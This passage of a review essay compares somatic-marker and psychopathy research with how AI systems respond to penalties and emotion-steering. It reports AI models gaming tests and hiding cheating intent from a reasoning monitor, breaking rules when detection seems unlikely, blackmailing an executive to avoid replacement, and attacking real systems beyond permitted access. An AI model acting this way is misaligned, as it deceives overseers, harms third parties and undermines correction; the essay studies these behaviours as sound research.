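Damasio's explanation is that emotional reactions from the past help people choose. He calls these reactions somatic markers, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a woman once lent money to a cousin and lost both the money and the friendship, and now a colleague asks her for a loan. On the account that Damasio (1996) gives in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, she would decide in four steps:

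1. She imagines saying yes.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex has stored a link between loans like this and how the last one made her feel, and it sets off a similar reaction. Her stomach may tighten.
3. Her brain registers the reaction together with the imagined loan, which marks the option as bad.
4. She rejects the option quickly or treats it with caution, and has fewer options left to reason about.

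Without markers, all the options seem about equally good, and the person has to compare them by logic, which is slow and prone to error. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio describes another patient who spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment.

A marker can work without the person noticing it. It can also bypass the body, because the brain can re-create the pattern of a bodily reaction without producing one. A marker that did both would be an affect-like mechanism without arousal or feeling. A machine could in principle have such a mechanism, although Damasio has since proposed building machines with vulnerable bodies. These possibilities also make the hypothesis harder to test, because a marker may have influenced a choice even if the person's skin did not react.

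### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues designed a card game to reproduce in the laboratory the kind of decision Elliot got wrong. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player which decks are good or when the game will end.

| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
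|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totaling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totaling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B loses $25 and a card from C or D gains $25. But the bad decks can look better at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives an order of cards in which deck B's first penalty comes with the ninth card. The first eight cards win $800, twice as much as eight cards from C or D could.

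In the original comparison, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mostly from the bad ones until they had lost their whole loan and needed to borrow more. In a later experiment, the researchers recorded skin conductance. Both groups reacted when they lost money, but only the healthy players began to sweat in the few seconds before drawing from a bad deck.

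The patients therefore reacted to punishment when it came. The prisoners with psychopathy in Arnett's study showed nearly the reverse pattern, learning from their losses even though their bodily reactions were, if anything, weak. Reacting to a punishment and learning from it seem separable, so a weak reaction alone does not explain why someone fails to learn.

Damasio also describes a version of the game in which the penalties were immediate and the rewards unpredictable. The patients still chose badly, which is hard to explain if they were just greedy for reward or indifferent to punishment. He concluded that they neglect the future consequences of their choices, good or bad. The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland object that each penalty in the original game comes with the card that causes it, so someone who thought only about the next card could still do well by choosing the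 deck with the better average.

### What the players knew

Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published the most famous result from the game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They interrupted 10 healthy players and 6 patients after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask what they knew about the game. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they began to sweat when about to draw from them and to prefer the good decks. Some of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. The researchers concluded that unconscious emotional signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that without these signals, knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

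In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the first conclusion. They suspected that vague questions had missed much of what the players knew, since people often don't mention things they are unsure about. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. Nearly every student who was choosing well could say which decks were best so far and support the answer with figures. When another 20 students answered the original questions, the results resembled those from 1997, so the difference probably came from the questions.

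If healthy players know that a deck is risky, that knowledge could make them sweat. Maia and McClelland also cite an experiment in which the good decks had the bigger swings between winning and losing. Players sweated more before drawing from the good decks, yet preferred them. The sweating may have reflected uncertainty about the next card rather than a judgment that the deck was bad.

Later experiments offer the hypothesis modest support. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies, with 1,147 healthy people in total, and found a correlation of .22 between skin responses before a choice and success in the game, so the responses predicted about 5% of the variation in success. The difference in skin response between bad and good decks was smaller still (.10, from eight studies), and there were signs of publication bias. These correlations also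 cannot show whether the bodily reaction improved the choice or whether players who understood the game reacted more.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their hypothesis does not require people to be ignorant of the odds. They saw much more important evidence in patients who know the odds and still choose badly. On their account, these patients lack the emotional signal that would make them act on what they know.

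Maia and McClelland proposed that the patients instead have trouble reversing a learned preference. The bad decks start well, so a player comes to like them and then has to stop. Fellows and Farah (2005) found in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* that a problem with reversal largely explained the patients' poor play. When they rearranged the cards so the bad decks no longer started well, the patients did about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) point out that patients without somatic markers should have struggled with the rearranged decks too.

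Bechara and colleagues answered that people need a stop signal before they can reverse a preference, and that a somatic marker could provide it. They added that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner than other players. Maia and McClelland thought the prefrontal cortex more likely sends the signal directly to the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps select actions, without involving the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* also rejects the idea that decisions normally depend on feedback from the body.

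Both sides accept that some patients can say which choice is bad and still make it. This finding matters more to the argument about AI than the route of the signal does. It is good evidence for premise 4, that reasoning alone does not produce restraint, and it does not depend on the diagnosis of psychopathy. It is weaker evidence that a lack of emotion is the cause, because a fault in reversing preferences could produce the same behavior.

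Blunted emotion can also be an advantage. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid either $2.50 or nothing. A $1 bet returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to bet every time. Healthy people often declined to bet, especially after a loss. Patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions kept betting and finished with more money. Their persistence helped because the bets were favorable, but it would have hurt them in the Iowa task.

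### Psychopathy and bodily signals

If people with psychopathy have the same problem as Elliot, they should do badly at the Iowa task, but the results are mixed. In 1999 Joseph Newman and two colleagues found that prisoners with psychopathy played about as well as other prisoners. In 2002 Derek Mitchell, James Blair and colleagues found that men with psychopathy made worse choices and learned less as the game went on. These men also had trouble on a separate test when the correct response switched, so they may have had the reversal problem that Maia and McClelland describe.

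Newman's earlier card game also required players to give up a choice that had been rewarded, but when there was a short pause after each result, prisoners with psychopathy played much like the other prisoners. A permanent lack of emotional signals would not easily explain that improvement. Attention would explain it better, and could also help explain why results on the Iowa task vary, since players of that task set their own pace.

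People might also produce bodily signals but fail to sense them accurately. Gao, Murphy and Kofler (2026) investigated this in a study of social exclusion, *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits*. Volunteers played a ball-tossing game with two computer-controlled players, who soon stopped throwing them the ball. More impulsive people reported more bodily sensations (a correlation of .36), such as a pounding heart, and more coldhearted people reported fewer (-.21). Fearlessness made no detectable difference.

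Gao and colleagues concluded that impulsive people over-report their sensations relative to their skin conductance. But reported sensations had almost no relationship with skin conductance across the whole group (-.05), so the mismatch may be a poor measure of how well anyone senses their body. The questionnaire asked about cold, trembling and a lump in the throat as well as sweating. The volunteers also made no risky choices, so the experiment could not show whether they used bodily signals to make decisions.

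### Damage in infancy

Elliot had about 35 years of normal emotional life before his operation, so he may have learned right from wrong with the help of emotions he later lost. Damage in infancy is therefore a better test of whether someone can acquire restraint without normal emotional learning.

In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described a woman and a man who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over the woman, and surgeons had removed a tumor from the man when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal basic cognitive abilities. As an adult, the woman stole and lied, could not keep a job, never expressed guilt and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Attempts to correct either patient's behavior failed.

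Unlike Elliot, the two patients reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level typical of children, mainly by asking how to avoid punishment. Their answers show that people can consider punishment when they discuss a problem without letting it govern what they do.

Anderson and colleagues thought the early damage had prevented the patients from learning complex social rules, and compared the result to psychopathy. This fits Blair's view that children need emotional responses to learn morality. It also means a system might need an affect-like mechanism while it is learning but manage with less of one later. However, Elliot could not keep his life in order even though he retained his moral knowledge.

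Two cases are weak evidence, especially since doctors are more likely to study patients whose lives have gone badly. Such early damage may also disrupt the development of planning and attention. The patients' misconduct was often impulsive and their attempts to hide it were childish, so they were poor examples of calculating manipulators. They resembled people with high Factor 2 scores at least as much as people whose main trait is a lack of feeling.

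### A woman with almost no fear

The case of a patient known as S.M. comes closest to a test of Lykken's low-fear hypothesis. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides, probably in late childhood. In a study published in 2011, Justin Feinstein, Damasio and colleagues took her to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her horror films. She reported almost no fear, although other films made her happy, sad or disgusted. In the shop she repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous snakes.

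Her lack of fear has put her in danger. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and she walked through the same park the next day. In an earlier conditioning experiment, she could say which colored slides came before a horn blast, but her skin did not react to them. The offenders with psychopathy in Birbaumer's experiment had similarly known what was coming without reacting to it. According to Simonovic and colleagues, people with amygdala damage choose badly in the Iowa task and show no skin response before drawing from the bad decks.

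Yet S.M. did not become a predator. Published accounts describe a friendly mother of three who has often been the victim of crime. If weak fear were enough to produce psychopathy, she should have been one of its clearest cases. She seems to have lost much of her caution around other people but kept her restraint toward them. She can still feel sadness and affection, and those emotions, or habits she formed early in life, may be enough to stop her from hurting anyone.

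S.M. is only one person, and she can still feel some fear. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues reported that breathing air high in carbon dioxide made her panic. The amygdala therefore seems necessary for fear of threats in the outside world, but not for all fear. Her case is strong evidence against any theory in which a lack of fear inevitably makes people callous. Weak fear could still contribute to psychopathy when combined with something else, such as a lack of concern for others.

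### Sutskever's comparison

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, used a case like Elliot's to discuss AI in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after "a stroke or an accident". The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a sign that emotions help make people effective agents, and suggested that emotions work like a value function.

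In reinforcement learning, engineers train an AI system by rewarding it for good results. A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is in. When a chess player carelessly loses a piece, for example, she can tell at once that she has made a mistake, without waiting until she loses the game. The expected outcome V in the learning equation is a very simple value function.

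Sutskever did not name the patient, but if he meant Elliot, he was right about the bad financial decisions and wrong about several other details. Elliot's damage came from a tumor and the operation to remove it. His emotions were flat but not absent. He had a quiet sense of humor and very occasional flashes of anger. The 1985 case report describes him spending hours deciding where to eat, not which socks to wear. He would compare restaurants' menus and seating plans, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still fail to decide.

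The more important problem is that Sutskever presented the loss of emotion as the cause of the bad decisions. That is Damasio's interpretation, and reversal experiments suggest another. Still, the clinical evidence partly supports the comparison. Patients in the Iowa task reacted when they lost money but not beforehand, as one might expect if they could register a reward or penalty but not predict its value. The comparison works less well for patients who knew which decks were bad, because they had an estimate of value but it didn't control their choices.

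Sutskever was also explaining competence, not restraint. Later in the interview, he said that an AI system can learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly". If he is right, the comparison gives little support to step 5, the claim that consequences cannot restrain a capable AI without an affect-like mechanism.

A value function would not guarantee restraint either, because its estimates depend on what training rewards. If engineers rewarded a trading system only for profit, its value function would assign a high value to profitable fraud. To make it assign a low value to fraud, they would have to penalize fraud in training, and the penalty would have to affect what the system does when nobody is checking.

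## How AI systems respond to penalties

Engineers can penalize fraud in a trading system in three ways. They can give the system a low score for fraud during training, which changes how it behaves afterward. They can describe a penalty in the system's instructions and rely on the system to take that penalty into account. Or they can measure fraud separately from profit and train the system to keep fraud below a set limit. A system may respond well to one kind of penalty and hardly at all to another.

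### Penalties during training

A modern AI system has parameters, often billions of numbers, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each attempt at a task a score, or reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The parameters usually stay fixed once a company releases the system. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice and the customer complains, it will probably give the next customer the same advice, unless someone retrains it or adds the complaint to the text it reads.

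In this kind of training, a punishment is just a low reward, and the minus sign has no special status. Suppose a trading system makes exactly ten trades in each training episode, earning 1 point for an honest trade and −5 for a fraudulent one. If the engineers add 5 to every reward, an honest trade earns 6 and a fraudulent one earns 0, so the system never loses points. Ten honest trades still beat nine honest trades and one fraud by 6 points. In general, adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps changes the total from G to

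G + cT

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best strategy if the episode has a fixed length, because the total rises by the same amount whatever the system does. It can still affect how quickly the system learns. It can also change the best strategy if the system controls how long an episode lasts. A robot that loses 1 point per second until it reaches a door should hurry, but if the engineers add 2 points per second, it gains 1 point per second and does better by never reaching the door.

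Punishing mistakes can be equivalent to rewarding restraint. One quiz might give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −3 for a wrong one, while another gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a formula that converts one scoring system into the other. In this case, it divides the first quiz's scores by 4 and adds 0.75. On both quizzes, a player should answer only if more than 75% sure.

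Some researchers believe that people with psychopathy respond normally to gains but weakly to losses. An AI system that learns from a single total of rewards and penalties can't have this problem unless its design treats gains and losses differently. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of several others, so a reward of 1 can make a behavior less likely if the other attempts earned 2. That reward then counts as a punishment under psychologists' definition, which covers any consequence that makes a behavior less likely.

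Penalties in training can teach a model to hold back. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small language model on logic puzzles, with 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The task resembles the passive avoidance tests that psychologists give to prisoners. Without a penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, wrong answers fell below 2%. The model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only about 10% of the easy ones, so it had not simply become less willing to answer in general.

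With a penalty of 10 points, the model at one stage of training declined 97% of the easy puzzles. It later answered most of them again but still declined nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it ended up declining everything. The researchers also trained a larger model on difficult mathematics problems. A 10-point penalty cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% but also led it to decline about a third of the problems.

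*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a model that was initially right about 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering stops being worthwhile when the penalty for a mistake exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. With penalties below that level, the model kept answering. With a penalty four times that level, it learned to decline at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight earlier attempts.

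The researchers in these experiments did not build in anything resembling fear, yet the models learned restraint from an ordinary score. This counts against step 5 of the argument, that consequences cannot restrain a capable AI without an affect-like mechanism, unless "affect-like" covers anything a system learns from a score. Whether training produces internal states that resemble emotions is a separate question.

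### Designs that treat harm separately

If fraud only costs points, a large enough profit can make it worthwhile. Constrained learning is meant to prevent this. Engineers measure harm as a cost, C, separate from the reward, R, and choose a limit, d, on the average cost. The system then learns to maximize

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where E means the expected, or average, value. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of each unit of harm. During training, the algorithm raises λ while harm is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while harm is under the limit.

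Suppose an aggressive trading strategy earns 100 with four violations a month, a careful one earns 80 with one violation, and the limit is one. The formula gives these scores:

| Price of a violation (λ) | Aggressive strategy | Careful strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 5 | 85 | 80 |
| 10 | 70 | 80 |

When the penalty λ is 10, the careful strategy scores higher than the aggressive one. If the aggressive strategy's earnings rose to 200, a fixed penalty of 10 would no longer be enough, but the algorithm would keep raising λ until it passed 40 and the careful strategy scored higher again. At any given moment, λ works like an ordinary penalty, but the engineers choose how much harm to allow and do not have to guess which penalty will keep harm to that level.

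A limit on harm applies only to the harm that engineers measure. If their software misses half of all violations, an AI system can commit two for every one they meant to allow. A limit on average harm also permits an occasional disaster if the system behaves well the rest of the time.

Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, designed something closer to an emotion to keep systems from forgetting disasters. A system that learns to avoid a disaster stops encountering it, and as newer experiences replace the old ones in training, it can forget what it learned and make the same mistake again.

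Intrinsic fear adds a second neural network, the fear model, which learns to recognize danger. Whenever a disaster happens, the algorithm labels the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe, and the fear model learns to tell them apart. The main network estimates the value of each action. The algorithm normally adjusts this estimate toward the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. With intrinsic fear, it first subtracts λF from that sum, where F is the fear model's estimate of the danger and λ here is the strength of the fear. If the sum is 10, the danger is 0.8 and the strength is 5, the estimate moves toward 6.

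This resembles fear conditioning, because situations that tend to come before harm become less attractive in themselves. It is also close to an affect-like mechanism, although it covers only the dangers of one task. But the fear model influences only what the main network learns. The system acts by choosing the action with the highest learned value, so it would still avoid the danger if engineers removed the fear model after training.

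Lipton and colleagues found that intrinsic fear improved performance on several Atari games. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this research and draws on studies of how people acquire and lose conditioned fears. A danger signal may help a system remember rare disasters, even though the puzzle-solving models learned to hold back without one.

### Deterrence and detection

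A system that can plan may also respond to a penalty it has never experienced. Suppose an agent would gain 10 points by breaking a rule and lose 100 if caught. If the chance of being caught is p, breaking the rule is worth, on average,

10 − 100p

The expected reward for breaking the rule is negative only if p, the chance of a penalty, is above 10%, so the agent obeys above that level and breaks the rule below it. Like the coat thief weighing up a fine, the agent has to estimate the odds and prefer the better outcome, but it doesn't have to dread the penalty.

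Such an agent's restraint depends on what it knows about its chances of being caught. Suppose half its opportunities carry a 30% chance of being caught and the other half a 2% chance. If the agent can't tell them apart, it faces an average chance of 16% and always obeys. If it learns to tell them apart, it breaks the rule whenever the chance is 2%, gaining an average of 8 points each time. The agent has become more capable and less restrained, though it gives the penalty the same weight as before. A penalty of 1,000 points would deter it even at 2%, but no penalty would deter it when it knew the chance was zero.

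*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) analyzes this problem in a simulated marketplace, where customer complaints damage the reputations of merchants who make false claims. A perfectly calculating merchant lies as much as it can without incurring a penalty. When the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%, the harm this merchant caused nearly quadrupled, from 0.023 to 0.088 on the paper's scale. A language model told to exploit the same tolerance did worse than the calculating merchant because it lied so much that its reputation collapsed.

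Penalties in training also depend on detection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. A monitor read a coding model's written reasoning and lowered the model's reward for signs of cheating. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

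### Threats and incentives in prompts

A threat in a prompt, the text given to a language model before it responds, does not change the model's parameters, so it can work only if the model takes the prompt into account. If the threat fails, the model may lack the knowledge needed to avoid the penalty, have that knowledge but give the penalty too little weight, or stop accounting for the penalty while focused on the task.

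Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested the popular belief that threats and tips make models perform better. They asked five models difficult science and engineering questions, repeating each question 25 times per prompt. Some prompts threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and others offered tips of up to a trillion dollars. None of these had a meaningful overall effect, although accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by as much as 36 percentage points. A shutdown threat written as an email made two models do worse because they sometimes answered the email instead of the question.

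These results are weak evidence about punishment insensitivity because they measure accuracy, not restraint. Threatening someone with a fine won't make him better at physics if he is already doing his best. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) did report changes in performance under threats, but acknowledges that its design cannot show what caused them. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the threat of losing money raised one small model's self-reported motivation from 81 to 89 but did not improve its performance. Cleckley's patients also expressed good intentions that had little effect on what they did.

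In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and found that each model had consistent preferences. They then gave the models writing tasks that left room for improvement, such as essays and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. Judges who had not seen the offers preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers simply told the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

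The models could evidently do better and could say which outcomes they preferred, so the failure seems to lie in how they valued those outcomes. Their preferences had little influence outside the multiple-choice test. Consequences still had some effect, since the models wrote somewhat worse when success would fund something harmful. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling models how they would be judged had little effect unless the incentive was part of the task's actual scoring.

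Penalties for wrong answers are a better test of restraint, because the model can avoid them by not answering. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The same kind of penalty had worked well in training. When the researchers trained a separate model on each penalty size, the models differed by 34 percentage points in how often they declined. A single model trained on penalties of different sizes, with the size stated in each prompt, also declined more often as the penalty rose, but only by 8 points.

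Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, investigated whether language models can predict their own errors. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when they had stated much lower confidence. The researchers calculated how each model would have scored if a program had used its stated confidence to decide when it should answer. GPT-5-mini's score on a very hard exam would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

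The model therefore had useful knowledge that it did not act on, like the patients in the Iowa task who knew which decks were bad. But it was also often confident about wrong answers, so even its improved score was below the 0 it would have earned by declining every question.

Moon told small models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they did not have to judge this themselves. The models still barely took account of the confidence the rules required. In another test, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference to how often the models declined to answer. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that rate from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the wording, but an experimenter who saw only the increase could have mistaken it for caution about the penalty.

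Moon also cites a study in which four leading models declined to answer more often as the required confidence rose, although at the higher levels they would have scored better by never answering. Larger models may therefore respond more to stated penalties than small ones do.

### When a fine makes compliance worse

Mentioning a penalty can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A regulation required an environmental certificate for large purchases, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule but no penalty, ten models complied every time. When the instructions also mentioned a $2,400 fine and a low chance of an audit, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Five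 models still complied every time.

The researchers compare this to a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as a price. Some of the models similarly weighed the fine against the savings, and breaking the rule was cheaper. These models responded to the consequences, but knowing about them weakened the restraint that the rule alone had produced.

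Across all the experiments, the models mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. They had usually noticed the rule, so their main failure was giving it too little weight. They also did not consistently compare the expected fine with the savings. When the rule was worded as optional, with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, even though the expected fine was much larger than the savings.

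Other experiments also suggest that models respond more to a threat's wording than to its consequences. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players decided how many tokens to contribute to a group. When players could punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, but language-model agents' contributions fell slightly.

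### Copying a rejected cheat

Vaid's own experiments tested how AI agents respond when another agent's cheating is accepted or rejected. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task honestly. When working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

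Rejecting a cheat discouraged other agents from cheating less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater.

Every agent's instructions stated the rule, so ignorance of it can't explain this. Attention may partly explain it. In teams where the record did not label cheats as accepted or rejected, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Many cited the acceptance as their reason, so they may have given the rule less weight once the system appeared to permit breaking it. A rejected cheat also shows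 other agents how to pass the faulty test, which could explain why some copied it anyway.

Vaid's results concern general deterrence, not specific deterrence, because the agents in these experiments were not punished for their own cheating. The results therefore do not show that the agents would have ignored a penalty of their own. Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

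### Discounting evidence of real harm

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

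Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation, and it clearly recognized evidence of real systems in only 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognize a real target, but during the incident it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

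Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When the model was about to commit to uploading the software, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised how often it said so from about 11% to 88%, but it took harmful steps about as often as before. This looks like a failure of valuation, because the model acknowledged that the harm might be real and continued anyway. A line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the software there, so it apparently gave weight to certain harm but very little to probable harm.

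Another test suggests that attention matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model must not touch any system outside the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Newman's prisoners also reacted more normally to a threat when their task directed attention to it. But the similarity is only in behavior, and a model may simply give more weight to recent instructions.

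Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized that its target was a real company, and its main mistake was assuming that it had permission to attack, which it hardly ever checked. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice prohibiting access reduced the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic's researchers asked who had authorized the attack, the model always admitted that nobody had.

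None of these models faced a stated penalty for attacking a real system, so the incidents are better evidence about whether models refrain from harm than about how they respond to punishment. Pressure to finish the task may also have contributed. When Anthropic gave a third model a way to abandon its exercise without penalty, the model took it in every replay that began when its original target became unavailable.

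Training again seems to have had more effect than information supplied during the task. Anthropic had removed from Mythos 5's training some exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. A version trained with more exercises similar to these showed less biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a 10-point scale compared with 4.1 for the released model. In simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did this only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so the test could not show what they would do to a target they believed was real.

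## Emotion-like representations in language models

The language models in these experiments may have learned something like fear from text, although nobody designed it into them. Companies first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, and its predictions improve if it accounts for how differently frightened and calm characters act. Further training teaches it to write the part of a helpful assistant. If what it learned about characters' emotions also influences what the assistant does, the model may already have an affect-like mechanism.

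In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-like representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

### Finding an emotion and changing it

As a model reads or writes, its activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to concepts.

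The researchers chose 171 words for emotions and had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that way. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through what the character did, said or thought. The researchers then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activity and calculated a direction for each emotion:

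v = (average activity in stories about this emotion) − (average activity across all the emotions)

The researchers represented each emotion concept as a direction in the model's activity and removed from it the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The further the model's activity points along the resulting direction, the more active that emotion concept is.

This measurement alone cannot show that the concept affects behavior. To test that, the researchers changed the model's activity, h, while it was working, a technique called steering:

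h ← h + s·v

A positive strength s adds the emotion and a negative s subtracts it. When s is 0.05, the change is 5% of the typical size of the model's activity. If the model then behaves differently, the emotion's direction can influence behavior, though it may not do so at the levels that occur naturally.

### A dangerous dose

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which a user tells the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they have taken. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the model's "afraid" representation became more active and its "calm" representation became less active. In another version, the user says they feel great and want more. The "terrified" representation was still more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, so it reflected the danger and not the user's mood.

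The offenders with psychopathy in Birbaumer's experiment knew which face came before pain but did not sweat when they saw it. Sonnet 4.5 showed no such gap between knowledge and reaction, but this test could hardly have revealed one. Experimenters can ask a person what he expects and measure his sweat separately, whereas a rise in the model's "afraid" activation may be part of how it represents the dose as dangerous. The danger was to the user, so the reaction is also closer to concern for someone else than to fear of a penalty.

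A test of preferences is better evidence that these directions represent things as good or bad. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and calculated a score for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by an average of 303.

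### Blackmail and cheating

In the study's most striking test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex's inbox reveals that the company will soon replace it with another AI system, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Steering at a strength of 0.05 had a large effect on how often the model blackmailed Kyle:

| Change to the model's activity | Runs with blackmail |
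|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Almost any interference might make a model behave badly, but general disruption would be unlikely to eliminate blackmail as well. Without interference, too, "desperate" tended to be more active, and "calm" less, in those of the scenario's six versions that led to more blackmail. The researchers measured the blackmail rates in an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released, because the final version recognized the test too readily to blackmail anyone.

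They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly subtracted the "desperate" representation and about 70% of the time when they strongly added it. With "calm", it cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted the representation and 10% when they added it. One task required the model to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With "desperate" added, the model checked ten numbers, assumed that the whole list was evenly spaced and used a shortcut formula that would give wrong totals for many other lists.

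The model's reasoning in that run contained no clear sign of desperation. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the model cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. A model's text therefore does not reliably reveal these internal states. Similarly, the men with psychopathic traits in Gao's speech experiment reported their own bodily reactions poorly.

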